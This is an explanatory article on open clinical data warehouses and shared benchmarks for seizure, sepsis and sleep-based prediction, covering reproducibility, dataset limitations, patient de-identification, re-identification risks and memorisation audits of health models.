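# Open clinical data and shared benchmarks for time-series prediction, and whether they make results reproducible

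## Why prediction results from different hospitals could not be compared

Clinical time-series prediction means forecasting a medical event, such as a seizure, sepsis or death, from one patient's measurements in time order. Some measurements are waveforms, which a machine samples continuously, like the electrical activity of the brain. Others are recorded at irregular times, like a blood test in the morning and a nurse's temperature reading a few hours later. A computer program, now usually a model fitted ("trained") on the records of past patients, turns the measurements taken so far into a risk score or an alarm.

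Many groups built prediction programs on their own hospital's records and reported how well they worked there. Readers of these papers could not tell which program was best, or whether any of them would work in another hospital. Researchers began using two remedies, open data warehouses and shared benchmarks. An open data warehouse is a maintained collection of patient records that outside researchers can obtain, freely or after an application. A shared benchmark goes further and specifies the data, the prediction task, the split between training and test patients, and the score, so that different groups can compare results.

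### Three forecasts

*Seizure prediction*, a review by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, reports that almost 1% of people have epilepsy and that drugs do not control the seizures in about 30% of those people. *Seizure Forecasting from Idea to Reality* (Dumanis, French and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of more than a thousand people in which an overwhelming majority chose the unpredictability of seizures as a top issue, however often their seizures came. A warning system typically uses intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG), the recording of brain activity from electrodes inside the skull, to tell the preictal period, just before a seizure, from the interictal period, between seizures. In the one clinical trial of a complete system that Kuhlmann and colleagues could describe, wires under the skin ran from the electrodes to a transmitter in the chest, which sent the signal to a hand-held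 unit. Lights on the unit showed whether the likelihood of a seizure was high, moderate or low, so that the patient could take precautions such as staying out of the water.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. If doctors and nurses in the intensive care unit (ICU) are warned of it, they can look for an infection and start antibiotics. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), the organisers' account of a 2019 international competition, reports that studies have linked each hour of delay in septic shock, the most severe form, to a 3.6–9.9% rise in mortality. The contestants' programs received up to 40 variables for every hour of a patient's stay: eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values and six demographic facts. Each hour, the programs had to predict sepsis with a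 yes or no, and the organisers wanted a yes between six and twelve hours before sepsis began.

The longest-range forecast is based on polysomnography (PSG), an overnight sleep study that records brain, heart, breathing and muscle signals together. Doctors usually order one to diagnose a sleep disorder such as apnoea. A risk model uses the same signals to estimate the probability that the patient will die, or develop a particular disease, in the following years. The physician does not need to act immediately, but decides whether to order further tests or see the patient more often. It may take a decade to learn whether the forecast was right.

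### What differed from study to study

Reyna and colleagues held their competition because they believed nobody could conclude anything from a difference in scores between two hospitals' published sepsis models. Published sepsis algorithms tended to solve subtly different problems. The teams used different cohorts (the patients who remain after a study applies its inclusion and exclusion rules), different input variables, and different rules for computing the label from the patient record. The label is the outcome a model has to predict. A loose rule for sepsis marks more patients as septic, including milder cases, than a strict rule does, so two models that both "predict sepsis" can be predicting different things.

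The most common score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases that a model correctly flags against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold is lowered. The area under it is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

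| Patient | Model's risk score | Developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | yes |
| C | 0.3 | yes |
| D | 0.7 | no |
| E | 0.2 | no |
| F | 0.1 | no |

Pair each septic patient with each patient who stayed free of sepsis, which makes nine pairs. A outranks D, E and F. B outranks E and F but not D, and so does C. Seven pairs out of nine are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half.)

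Suppose that D had just come out of surgery, and that a second hospital's study excludes surgical patients. The model and its risk scores are the same, but the six remaining pairs are all in the right order, so the AUROC rises from middling to a perfect 1. Because an exclusion rule alone can change the AUROC this much, an AUROC of 0.78 from one hospital and 0.85 from another are very little evidence of which model is better.

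The AUROC also does not measure some things clinicians care about. Reyna and colleagues object that it does not explicitly reward early detection or penalise false alarms. Other teams report different scores, and these cannot be converted into one another.

A reader would struggle to rebuild both models and run them side by side. Reyna and colleagues considered the algorithms "nearly impossible to adequately describe in a research article", and Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020) explain some of the reasons in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*. A model can have millions of parameters, and the software library silently sets many options to defaults that may change between versions. Training also involves chance, so every run produces a slightly different model unless the analyst fixes the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number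 generator. Beam and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, in which changing the seeds alone could inflate estimated performance as much as twofold. Reinforcement learning may well be more erratic than sepsis prediction, so the twofold figure may not apply to sepsis models. The reader would also need the patients' records, which hospitals normally do not share.

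### The early claims about seizures

Seizure researchers ran into these problems well before the sepsis competition, and their history is the best evidence that the problems matter. They have studied whether seizures are predictable since the 1970s, and by around 2000 the results looked very good. *Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods* (Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2004) lists 14 studies from 1998 to 2003. Eleven reported a sensitivity (the share of seizures predicted) of between 81 and 100%.

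The evidence in the same table was also thin. The studies had between 4 and 59 patients, and each team used its own patients. Seven of the 14 studies examined only the period before seizures and no interictal recordings, so they could not count false alarms. Sensitivity is meaningless without that count, because an alarm that is always on would predict every seizure.

Maiwald and colleagues worked out how well a useless method can do. Let alarms go off at random, $F$ times an hour, and let each one count as correct if a seizure falls within a window of $W$ hours. The expected sensitivity is then the probability of at least one alarm in a window of that length:

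$$S \approx 1 - e^{-FW}$$

With one false alarm an hour and a 50-minute window, alarms raised at random would predict 57% of events. A timer that raises the alarm at regular intervals would predict 83%, which is comparable to the published results.

They then ran three of the published methods on the same 21 patients, with 582 hours of iEEG and 88 seizures, allowing between 1 and 3.6 false alarms a day.

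| Method | Earlier reports | Sensitivity on the common 21 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamical similarity index | 83–96% of seizures in four studies | 21–42% |
| Effective correlation dimension | 94% of seizures in 16 patients, later 47% in 59 | 13–30% |
| Accumulated energy | about 90% of preictal periods recognised, in five patients | 18–31% |

The fall in the middle row comes from the method's rule for counting warnings. The effective correlation dimension measures the signal's complexity, and the method detects drops in it. Originally, a drop counted as a warning only if it was larger than every drop in the interictal recording. That rule guarantees zero false alarms on the data in hand, which is what the early papers reported. But each further hour of interictal recording can raise that threshold and never lower it. With about 24 interictal hours per patient, only one of the 88 seizures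 had a qualifying drop before it, and Maiwald and colleagues had to loosen the rule to get even 13%. The accumulated energy method required the seizure's start time in advance, so they had to build a version that could run forwards in time.

Some of the fall comes from the cap on false alarms, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the old results. If one false alarm an hour is allowed, the similarity index rises back to nearly 100%. But a typical patient with drug-resistant epilepsy has only about three seizures a month, so at least 98% of the alarms would be false.

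Several groups reached similar results, and Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues (2006), in the landmark review *Seizure prediction*, concluded that newer evaluations could not reproduce the optimistic findings of the 1990s. Kuhlmann and colleagues quote the review as saying that the literature "allows no definite conclusion as to whether seizures are predictable" by algorithms that run forwards in time. This left prediction unproven but not ruled out, and specialists continued to disagree about how much of the earlier findings still held. Kuhlmann and colleagues write that rigorous tests found no prediction above chance, but Maiwald and colleagues had found all three of their methods better than random alarms, though too weak for clinical use. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, gave two possible explanations for such modest successes. Either seizures are partly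 predictable, or researchers had compared their algorithms with the wrong kind of random predictor. For example, a random predictor that fires at a constant rate is a poor comparison for an algorithm whose alarm rate changes after every seizure.

Results repeatedly looked less impressive on longer recordings. In *Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes*, Alvarado-Rojas, Valderrama and colleagues (2014) tested one measure on 531 days of continuous iEEG from 53 patients. It performed better than chance in seven patients, compared with the two or three expected by luck. An earlier study of 18 patients had reported a sensitivity of 97.5%, but its recordings had gaps between the preictal and interictal segments, and Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues declined to compare the two results directly. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that, across the literature,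 short, partial or interrupted recordings gave better-looking results than large ones. They attributed this to selective choice of interictal data and to testing algorithms on the same data used to develop them.

Results from different seizure-prediction groups usually could not be compared because each group developed and evaluated its algorithms on its own data, as *A common strategy and database* (Schelter, Feldwisch-Drentrup and colleagues, 2009) explains. Researchers responded by testing their methods on the same patients. In 2002, 51 researchers from 16 centres met in Bonn, where each participating group presented its results on five data sets distributed in advance (*The First International Collaborative Workshop on Seizure Prediction*, 2005). Five years later, a group in Freiburg opened a contest for the same reason, using continuous recordings from three patients. Entrants trained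 their programs on the first part of the recordings, and the organisers ran the finished programs on the rest, supplying the signal piece by piece so that no program could use later data. Fewer than ten groups entered this contest and its 2009 successor, and none predicted seizures better than chance, though later and much larger contests had better results.

The trial of the implanted warning device is still the strongest evidence that some people's seizures are predictable, but published counts of its successes differ. Kuhlmann and colleagues count nine people with above-chance warnings out of the nine who had enough seizures to assess, while Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues count eight out of eleven. More than a decade after the trial, *Seizure forecasting* (Karoly, Stirling and colleagues, 2026) still describes real-world forward-looking validation as rare.

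### Rerun, retrained, moved

Mormann and colleagues used the word "reproduce" loosely when they wrote that later evaluations "could not reproduce" the early findings. Beam and colleagues call a result reproducible if an independent group gets the same result from the same data and analysis code, and replicable if an independent group reaches the same finding with new data that address the same question. Prediction models need a third term, generalisation, which means how well a trained model performs on patients, hospitals, devices or years it was not trained on.

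An invented sepsis model shows how these come apart. A team at hospital A trains it and reports an AUROC of 0.80.

- An outside group obtains the team's data file and code, runs them, and gets 0.80. The result is reproducible.
- Another group follows the same recipe at hospital B, training a fresh model on B's patients and testing it on others there, and gets 0.79. The finding, that these variables forecast sepsis about this well, has replicated.
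- Someone copies A's trained model to hospital B without changing anything, and it scores 0.66. The model does not generalise to B.

Prediction results from two hospitals can differ without contradicting each other, because the hospitals may collect data differently. For example, doctors at hospital A might order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, so the presence of a result is a strong sign of sepsis, while hospital B measures lactate in everyone. A model trained at B would learn to ignore whether a result is present, but a model trained at A would still rely on it when used at B. Reyna and colleagues saw a similar effect in the 2019 competition, where algorithms that had learned one hospital's data-collection habits typically did worse at a hospital whose data had not been used to train them.

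By these definitions, the early seizure findings failed to replicate, but they may still have been reproducible. Few outsiders had the recordings needed to check.

### The argument for sharing

The case for open data and shared benchmarks takes the sources of difference one at a time.

1. If every group uses the same patient records, a difference in score can no longer come from one group having had easier patients.
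2. If the cohort, the label, the moment of prediction and the score are fixed as well, it can no longer come from groups having solved different problems or marked their own work differently. What remains is the algorithm, plus luck.
3. If groups hand over working code, nobody has to rebuild a method from a few pages of prose.
4. If the data and the code stay available, anyone can rerun old algorithms when a flaw turns up in the test or a better method comes along.

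Maiwald and colleagues had to write their own versions of other people's methods. They thank Klaus Lehnertz, who had helped devise one of these methods, the effective correlation dimension, for reference data to check their version against. Without his help, a low score might have meant only that they had programmed the method wrongly.

The argument assumes that the benchmark's fixed label and score are good ones, and that the patients in the shared data resemble those on whom doctors will use the model. Either assumption can be wrong, and a badly chosen label gives every entrant the same mistake. Step 2 also still allows algorithms to pass by luck, and more will do so as the number of entries grows. If a hundred worthless algorithms each face a test that chance passes 5% of the time, about five will pass. In *Seizure prediction*, a sceptical conference abstract, Lehnertz complains that competitions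 have encouraged this ("try sufficiently many and one will be significant") and that overoptimistic claims persist although good recordings are now public. Kuhlmann and colleagues add that repeated use of the same recordings makes the conclusions less reliable.

Sharing data also does not guarantee that a result is correct. Rerunning a flawed analysis exactly gives the same flawed number, and Beam and colleagues state that a reproducible study is not necessarily a correct one. They want a model reproduced, and ideally replicated, before any hospital deploys it, and they think only randomised trials can establish whether patients do better. Kuhlmann and colleagues see stored recordings as a way to screen out algorithms that fail even on old data before anyone tries them on a patient.

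## Choosing a data collection: what the open ones contain and leave out

Patients in a shared collection may differ from those on whom doctors will use a model, depending on which hospitals supplied the records, which patients the curators kept, and what they changed before release. Intensive-care researchers mostly use the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its curators have documented how they make it.

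### From hospital system to research file

Hospitals buy computer systems to treat and bill patients. Merchant explains in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* that the records are spread across several of these systems, and that preparing them for outsiders to analyse is difficult and expensive.

*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the current series, was built from a list of every patient who entered the emergency department or an ICU between 2008 and 2022. The team took these patients' laboratory results, prescriptions and diagnoses from the hospital-wide record system, and their bedside readings, infusions and procedures from the ICU's own system. The team merged tables and dropped the audit trails but deliberately did not clean the values, so users have to deal with implausible readings themselves. The team also removed names and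 other identifiers, gave each patient a random number, and moved all dates into the years 2100 to 2200.

MIMIC-IV shifts all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, so two blood tests taken four hours apart stay four hours apart. But two patients who both seem to arrive in 2130 may have arrived years apart. Users see only a three-year range for each patient, such as 2011–2013. The older MIMIC-III kept the season and the day of the week but hid the year, according to the MIMIC documentation, so researchers need it to study winter infections but need MIMIC-IV to study how care changed over a decade.

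The random patient number also links MIMIC-IV to companion collections of clinical notes, emergency-department observations and chest X-rays, but each link reduces the number of patients available. The X-rays cover only 2011 to 2016 and only people who came through the emergency department, so a model that combines X-rays with blood tests is trained only on that group. MIMIC-IV itself leaves out people who were under 18 at their first visit and people on an enhanced-protection list, according to Brown BCBI's *MIMIC-IV* guide. Dates of death come from hospital and state records, but the curators delete any that fall more than a year after the last discharge, so the data can't be used to study three-year survival.

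Curators also make mistakes, and new versions correct them. In version 2.0 of MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues added state death records, and the number of ICU patients with a date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. Anyone who had used the earlier field to find deaths after discharge would have counted 15,621 dead patients as survivors. Version 3.0, released in July 2024, accidentally changed the code numbers of some laboratory tests, and version 3.1 restored them three months later. A program that looked up a test by its old number could have missed it without producing an error. Readers therefore need the version number, as well as the name MIMIC-IV, to rerun an analysis.

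Users download MIMIC from PhysioNet, a repository managed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). PhysioNet opened in 1999 and has more than 250,000 registered users. It holds over 400 data sets, most of them from after 2020, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*. PhysioNet reviews every submission, and contributors must have generated the data themselves and show ethical approval, as Clifford (2026) explains in *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. The competition site Kaggle, by contrast, leaves quality and provenance largely to the uploader. The rules do differ, although Clifford is hardly a neutral judge, since he runs PhysioNet's annual competitions.

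### The main collections

"Application" in the table means researchers must apply and accept terms of use. Most of these collections also require training. Hz means samples per second.

| Collection | Source and years | Size | Sampling | Outcomes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One Boston hospital, 2001–2012 | Over 40,000 ICU patients | Vital signs about hourly; waveforms for some patients | Death, diagnoses, length of stay | Application |
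| MIMIC-IV (3.1) | Same hospital, 2008–2022 | 364,627 patients; 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 of them | Irregular charted values | Death up to a year after discharge, diagnoses | Application |
| eICU | About 200 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | About 200,000 ICU stays | Vital signs every 5 minutes | Death in hospital, diagnoses | Application |
| HiRID | Bern, Switzerland, 2008–2016 | About 34,000 ICU stays | Up to every 2 minutes | Death in the ICU | Application |
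| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam, 2003–2016 | About 23,000 ICU stays | Up to every minute | Death, length of stay | Application |
| VitalDB | Seoul, 2016–2017 | About 6,400 operations | Waveforms up to 500 Hz | Events during surgery, death in hospital | Free download |
| MC-MED | Stanford emergency department, 2020–2022 | 118,000 visits by 70,000 patients | Continuous waveforms; vital signs every minute | Deterioration, admission | Application |
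| Human Sleep Project (2026 contest set) | Five US institutions | 6,600 overnight recordings for training | Varies by site and device | Later diagnosis of cognitive impairment | Brain Data Science Platform |
| CHB-MIT | Boston Children's Hospital, released 2010 | 22 patients | Scalp recordings at 256 Hz | 198 marked seizures | Free download |
| EPILEPSIAE | Freiburg, Coimbra and Paris | About 275 patients | 250–2,500 Hz, over several days | Marked seizures | Paid licence |
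| NeuroVista contest data | Melbourne, from 2010 | 3 patients with implants | iEEG at 400 Hz, over months | Preictal and interictal segments | Registration |
| OhioT1DM | People with type 1 diabetes, US | 12 people, eight weeks each | Glucose every 5 minutes | Later glucose values | Application |

MC-MED is one of the newer collections, released in March 2025 according to *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The paper emphasizes its long waveform recordings, which few collections of that size have. The sleep set, from PhysioNet's 2026 competition, is newer still.

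MIMIC-III, whose figures in the table come from PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (2016), overlaps with MIMIC-IV in the row below it. Both include data from the same hospital for 2008 to 2012. A team that develops a model on one and tests it on the other has not tested it at a new hospital, and may have tested it on some of the same patients. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, trained a model on eICU and MIMIC-IV together, adapted it to MIMIC-III, and found that it beat models trained on MIMIC-III alone. They credit the size and diversity of the first training set. That may be right, since the method also helped, though less consistently, when they held out eICU instead. But unless someone removes the shared patients, the MIMIC-III result is weak evidence that the model works on new patients.

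### Matching the collection to the question

Predicting a rare outcome requires many patients, but a few days of data on each is usually enough. Even a very large collection can contain rather few cases of the outcome once it is restricted to the relevant patients. Keoliya and colleagues started from MC-MED's 118,000 visits, but restricting their sepsis task to patients at risk left about 11,000 cases, of which 3.63%, or roughly 400, were septic. The same collection provided far more events for their task of predicting a sudden worsening of vital signs, which kept 68,000 cases, of which 13.2%, or about 9,000, had the event.

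Requiring waveforms excludes still more patients. *Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 prediction tasks that use raw waveforms. Its eligibility rules left 8,535 patients from MIMIC-III, 5,346 from VitalDB and 15,852 from MC-MED.

Seizure forecasting often needs the opposite kind of collection, with few patients and very long recordings. As Yang, Truong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting*, a preictal recording from one patient can look like an ordinary recording from another, so a model usually does better when researchers tune it to the individual. They describe the seizure collection of Temple University Hospital as the world's largest public one, with more than 4,000 patients. Its recordings begin only 5 to 35 minutes before the seizure, so researchers can't use them to train a model to give an hour's warning.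 Some patients' seizures also seem to follow cycles of up to a month, which a few days of recording in hospital cannot reveal. The three NeuroVista contest patients are therefore more useful than Temple's thousands for building a personal model, though they are nearly useless for estimating how many people with epilepsy such a model would help.

Anyone who wants a model to work in other hospitals needs records from several, because hospitals differ even within one country. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* compares 5,000 eICU patients with MIMIC-IV and reports hospital mortality of 9.2% in the eICU sample and 10.9% in MIMIC-IV, with prolonged ICU stay rates of 25.6% and 32.0%, respectively.

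A collection from several hospitals can also be dominated by one of them. PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies* (2026) supplies training recordings from three institutions and keeps two others for hidden validation and testing, which is a good design for measuring generalisation. But one institution contributed 5,139 of the 6,600 training recordings and another only 319, so a model could do very well in training by fitting to the first site's equipment and learning little from the other two sites.

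### How many events are left for the test

Suppose a team has 10,000 ICU stays after exclusions, and 200 of them (2%) end in the outcome. If the team sets aside 15% of the stays for the final test, the test set has 1,500 stays, about 30 of them with the outcome.

Thirty events can't say much. If the model catches 21 of them, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%. The AUROC is hardly better off. Its standard error follows approximately from a formula of Hanley's, which Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, used in their review of ICU models:

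$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, $n_1$ the number of events, $n_0$ the number of stays without the event, $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. With $A = 0.80$, $n_1 = 30$ and $n_0 = 1{,}470$, the standard error is 0.049, so the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.90. Most published differences between competing models would be smaller than the width of this interval.

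Adding more patients without the event barely narrows the interval. Doubling $n_0$ only reduces the standard error from 0.0489 to 0.0488. The team needs more events, and halving the interval would take about 120 in the test set, or 40,000 stays in all. The formula is also optimistic because it treats stays as independent, when one patient can have several. Even in a collection with hundreds of thousands of patients, the number to check is how many had the outcome after the exclusions.

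Many studies are smaller than the example. Kallout (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, reviewed 1,307 studies that used open ICU collections and found a median of 4,282 participants. If 2% of patients had the outcome and 15% were held out for testing, a study of that size would have about 13 events in its test set. Two-thirds of the studies looked at death, which is much more common in intensive care. At 10% mortality, the same test set would have about 64 deaths.

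### A few hospitals, most of the papers

Kallout found that 905 of the 1,307 studies used MIMIC-III, 197 used MIMIC-IV and 196 used eICU. Six used AmsterdamUMCdb, and none used HiRID, which records vital signs far more often than MIMIC-III. Over 90% of the studies used a single collection.

MIMIC is used more partly because it came out earlier. The two European collections were only a few years old when Kallout's search ended in August 2022, and researchers had already written a lot of shared code for MIMIC. But Rockenschaub and colleagues searched until December 2023 and found much the same. Of 572 studies that predicted deterioration in the ICU, 344 used MIMIC.

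MIMIC-III comes from one Boston hospital, so even if hundreds of papers report that some blood test predicts death in this data, their agreement is weak evidence that the finding holds in Lagos or even in Chicago. Local habits, such as which patients get a lactate test, affect all of these papers. Kallout reports that 84% of the studies that looked for associations rather than predictions found a statistically significant one. Some of those findings must be due to chance, and testing them again on the same patients will not show which.

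The same collections dominate even when researchers test a model on data from a second hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues found 84 such studies, of which 77 used American data and 36 used only MIMIC and eICU. They couldn't reliably determine whether models generalise differently depending on where their data come from, because only 14 of the 84 studies used neither MIMIC nor eICU.

All the ICU collections in the table come from the United States, Switzerland or the Netherlands. Heart recordings come from a somewhat wider range of countries, and Clifford lists public collections from Brazil and China. But he reports that no published general-purpose heart model has used any data from Africa, and that much of South-East Asia is also missing. A model may still work in those places, but there is no open collection to test it on.

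### Who pays for the upkeep

The people who maintain these collections answer that data cost money even when users pay nothing. Clifford lists the work of collecting, hosting, serving and curating, and says that the burden of curation is rising so fast that doing it properly is almost impossible. In the late 1970s, for example, the team behind PhysioNet's first data set labelled about 109,000 heartbeats by hand. A recent collection has more than ten million heart recordings, and no hospital can afford to have experts read them all, so curators rely on a single reader or an algorithm. Merchant also reports that academic incentives have long favoured publications over preparing data for others.

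The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have funded PhysioNet for almost 30 years, so researchers in more than 180 countries depend on one government for access to it. In March 2025, according to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), the NIH put the repository under review for possible changes to comply with federal directives. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays in approving new users because of staffing changes, as it had two years earlier.

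American law also limits who can get access to the data. Since July 2025 PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain controlled-access data sets to comply with a Justice Department rule (PhysioNet, *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, 2025). In Kallout's review, 689 of the 1,307 studies had corresponding authors in China, more than in any other country. Some of these authors may no longer be able to download the data they used.

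Clifford calls charging for access "antithetical to the whole ethos" of PhysioNet. He would rather have vetted volunteers share the curation, as on Wikipedia, or use the competitions' hidden test data as an independent check for companies seeking regulatory approval. However, he does favour fees for new collections in poorer countries. Researchers from rich countries would pay, local researchers would control the data, and records would move to a common repository after perhaps ten years. This might add data from some of the missing regions, but until the records moved, outside groups in rich countries would have to pay to check anyone's results.

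## Giving researchers access while protecting patients

Even free clinical datasets contain the records of patients who expected confidentiality. Curators therefore de-identify the records before release by removing or altering whatever ties them to a named person. Each change removes information a researcher might have wanted, and some patients can still be recognised.

American collections mostly follow the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 federal law that limits what hospitals and insurers may disclose. The US health department, HHS, describes two ways to comply. Expert Determination requires a specialist to conclude that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small, and to document why. Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and fingerprints, and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify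 a patient.

### One record, before and after

The sleep recordings in PhysioNet's 2026 contest follow Safe Harbor. According to PhysioNet, the curators replaced personal identifiers with random ones, recorded every age above 89 as 90, and shifted each patient's dates by a random whole number of days, up to 365 in either direction. For example, one patient's dates might all move back 227 days.

| Field | Hospital's record | Released record |
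|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Ellery | (removed) |
| Patient number | 4471902 | 83016, drawn at random |
| Age at sleep study | 93 | 90 |
| Sleep study | Monday 14 January 2019 | Friday 1 June 2018 |
| Diagnosis of cognitive impairment | Monday 21 March 2022 | Friday 6 August 2021 |
| Gap between the two | 1,162 days | 1,162 days |
| Brain, heart and breathing signals | As recorded | Unchanged |

As in MIMIC-IV, both dates shifted by the same number of days, so the interval between them is still correct. Contest entrants predict whether a diagnosis follows within one to six years of the study, and the answer for this patient is yes in both columns. But the shifted date places a winter recording in summer, and its weekday and year are also wrong. Two people who slept in the same laboratory on the same night can have recording dates 730 days apart.

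These date errors spoil studies of winter infections and any study that matches patients to outside daily records, such as heat or air pollution. Researchers also can't use the dates to trace an outbreak. If a hospital replaced its equipment in March 2020, a patient recorded within a year of the change may be dated to the wrong side of it. Slow trends over a decade are preserved fairly well, because no date is wrong by more than a year.

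Older people develop dementia more often, so the contest compares patients within two years of each other's age to stop a model from scoring well on age alone. This protection fails among the oldest patients because the age rule counts a 91-year-old and a 99-year-old both as 90.

Shifted dates do not obviously satisfy Safe Harbor. HHS allows only the year of a date to remain and forbids releasing derivatives of a listed identifier. The curators evidently believe that a shifted date contains no part of the true one. Researchers who need true dates can legally get them in a "limited data set", which a hospital may release only under a signed agreement.

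### Recognising a patient without a name

Replacing a patient's name with a random number protects him only from people who know nothing else about him. Someone who knows the gaps between his hospital visits can search the shifted dates for the same gaps. Suppose a neighbour remembers when a man had an operation and when he went back to hospital three times. If each of the three gaps is equally likely to be any number of days from 1 to 30, there are $30^3 = 27{,}000$ possible patterns, and about 69% of 10,000 such patients would have a pattern that nobody else shares. Fewer real patients would be unique on three gaps alone, since many follow-up visits come after exactly a week, but real records often have hundreds of entries, which makes them easier to tell apart.

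Some events identify a patient on their own. HHS gives the example of a woman who gives birth to an unusually large number of babies at once and appears in the news. A hospital that knows of the coverage can't claim Safe Harbor while her record still shows the birth. However, HHS does not count knowing about published re-identification methods as actual knowledge that a patient could be identified, so a hospital that knows about them can still use Safe Harbor.

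Waveforms raise a separate problem because the signal itself differs from person to person. The shape of a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram (ECG) depends partly on the heart's anatomy, and researchers have proposed using it in place of fingerprints. Safe Harbor bans "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", but HHS's list does not mention heart or brain recordings, and the sleep contest's data include full nights of both.

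### What the attackers already had

Published attacks usually assume that the attacker already holds a good deal of information, and their success rates mean little without knowing what that information is. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) used heart recordings (ECGs) from just over 100 people in five public collections. The attacker already has named ECGs, perhaps from a leaked medical file or a wearable device, and looks for the same people in an anonymous release. The attack was 85% accurate. It wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to someone whose named ECG the attacker had, and it missed 12.8% of the people it should have found.

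Wang and colleagues call these conditions realistic, which seems generous because they drew the attacker's samples from the same public recordings they attacked. A real attacker's sample would usually come from a different device and a different year. The error rates also matter more in a larger collection. If an attacker had named ECGs for ten people in a collection of 1,000, the attack would, at the same error rates, find about nine of the ten and wrongly match about 154 of the other 990, so roughly 95% of its matches would be false. An attacker who also knew each person's age and sex could discard many of the false matches.

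The accuracy of identifying people from scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) varies widely. In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), three neural networks were trained to recognise 54 people from one session and tested on another. Their balanced accuracy was 26–49%, compared with just under 2% for guessing. *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) reports that one network reached 92% accuracy on the seizure recordings from Temple University Hospital but only 2% on another data set.

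Both papers propose adding small disturbances to the signal to hide who it came from. On the Temple recordings, the better of two versions still left that network 61% accurate. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) describes a defence that works on one mathematical summary of the signal, and states that an attacker who reads the signal in another form can still identify people to a substantial degree. Any such disturbance also means that researchers no longer analyse the original recording.

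Someone can recognise that two recordings come from the same person without learning that person's name. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, rated 34 kinds of brain data from 1 (low likelihood) to 5 (high). Unprocessed EEG received a 3 for singling a person out but only a 2 for re-identification, because there are few public databases of named brain recordings to match it against. The ratings are the opinions of researchers who work with such data and mostly want to keep sharing it. They cover only non-invasive methods and brains without visible abnormalities, which leaves out the iEEG that seizure forecasters use.

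Pernet and colleagues also give the clearest figures on how much the number of candidates affects the risk of re-identification. Software can reconstruct a face from an MRI scan and compare it with photographs. Even after curators removed the faces from the scans, this attack picked the right person from 157 candidates 9.6% of the time. Its success rate fell to 0.8% with 6,500 candidates and to 0.03% with 865,000. That last rate is about 260 times better than guessing, but too low to be useful to someone looking for a particular patient. If an attacker already knows that the patient was in a small study, the rate for 157 candidates is the relevant one.

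### Models that remember their patients

Outsiders who want to check a prediction model may need the trained model as well as the data, and a trained model can retain details of patients in its training data. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV to extend a patient's history one medical code at a time. They gave it varying amounts of a patient's record with the sensitive diagnoses removed, and flagged the patient if the model produced such a diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations.

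The model flagged nobody when prompted with age alone. With the first 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for a mental-health condition and was right about 72% of them. A correct guess does not prove memorisation, because a good doctor can also infer a hidden diagnosis from the rest of a record. One flagged patient, for example, had a laboratory result typical of HIV. Another was a 48-year-old whose prompt showed little more than a history of falls, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues think cases like the second need investigation, and they want extra care for people with rare diagnoses and for patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC.

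In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) compared patients a model had trained on with patients it had never seen, to separate memorisation from medical inference. They trained the model on 228,508 people from MIMIC-IV. When given the start of a medical history that matched only one training patient, who had depression, the model produced the depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations. The figure for unseen patients with depression was 16.8%, so the model showed no sign of remembering this diagnosis. However, the prompts were short, and some diagnoses came too late in the record for the test to cover.

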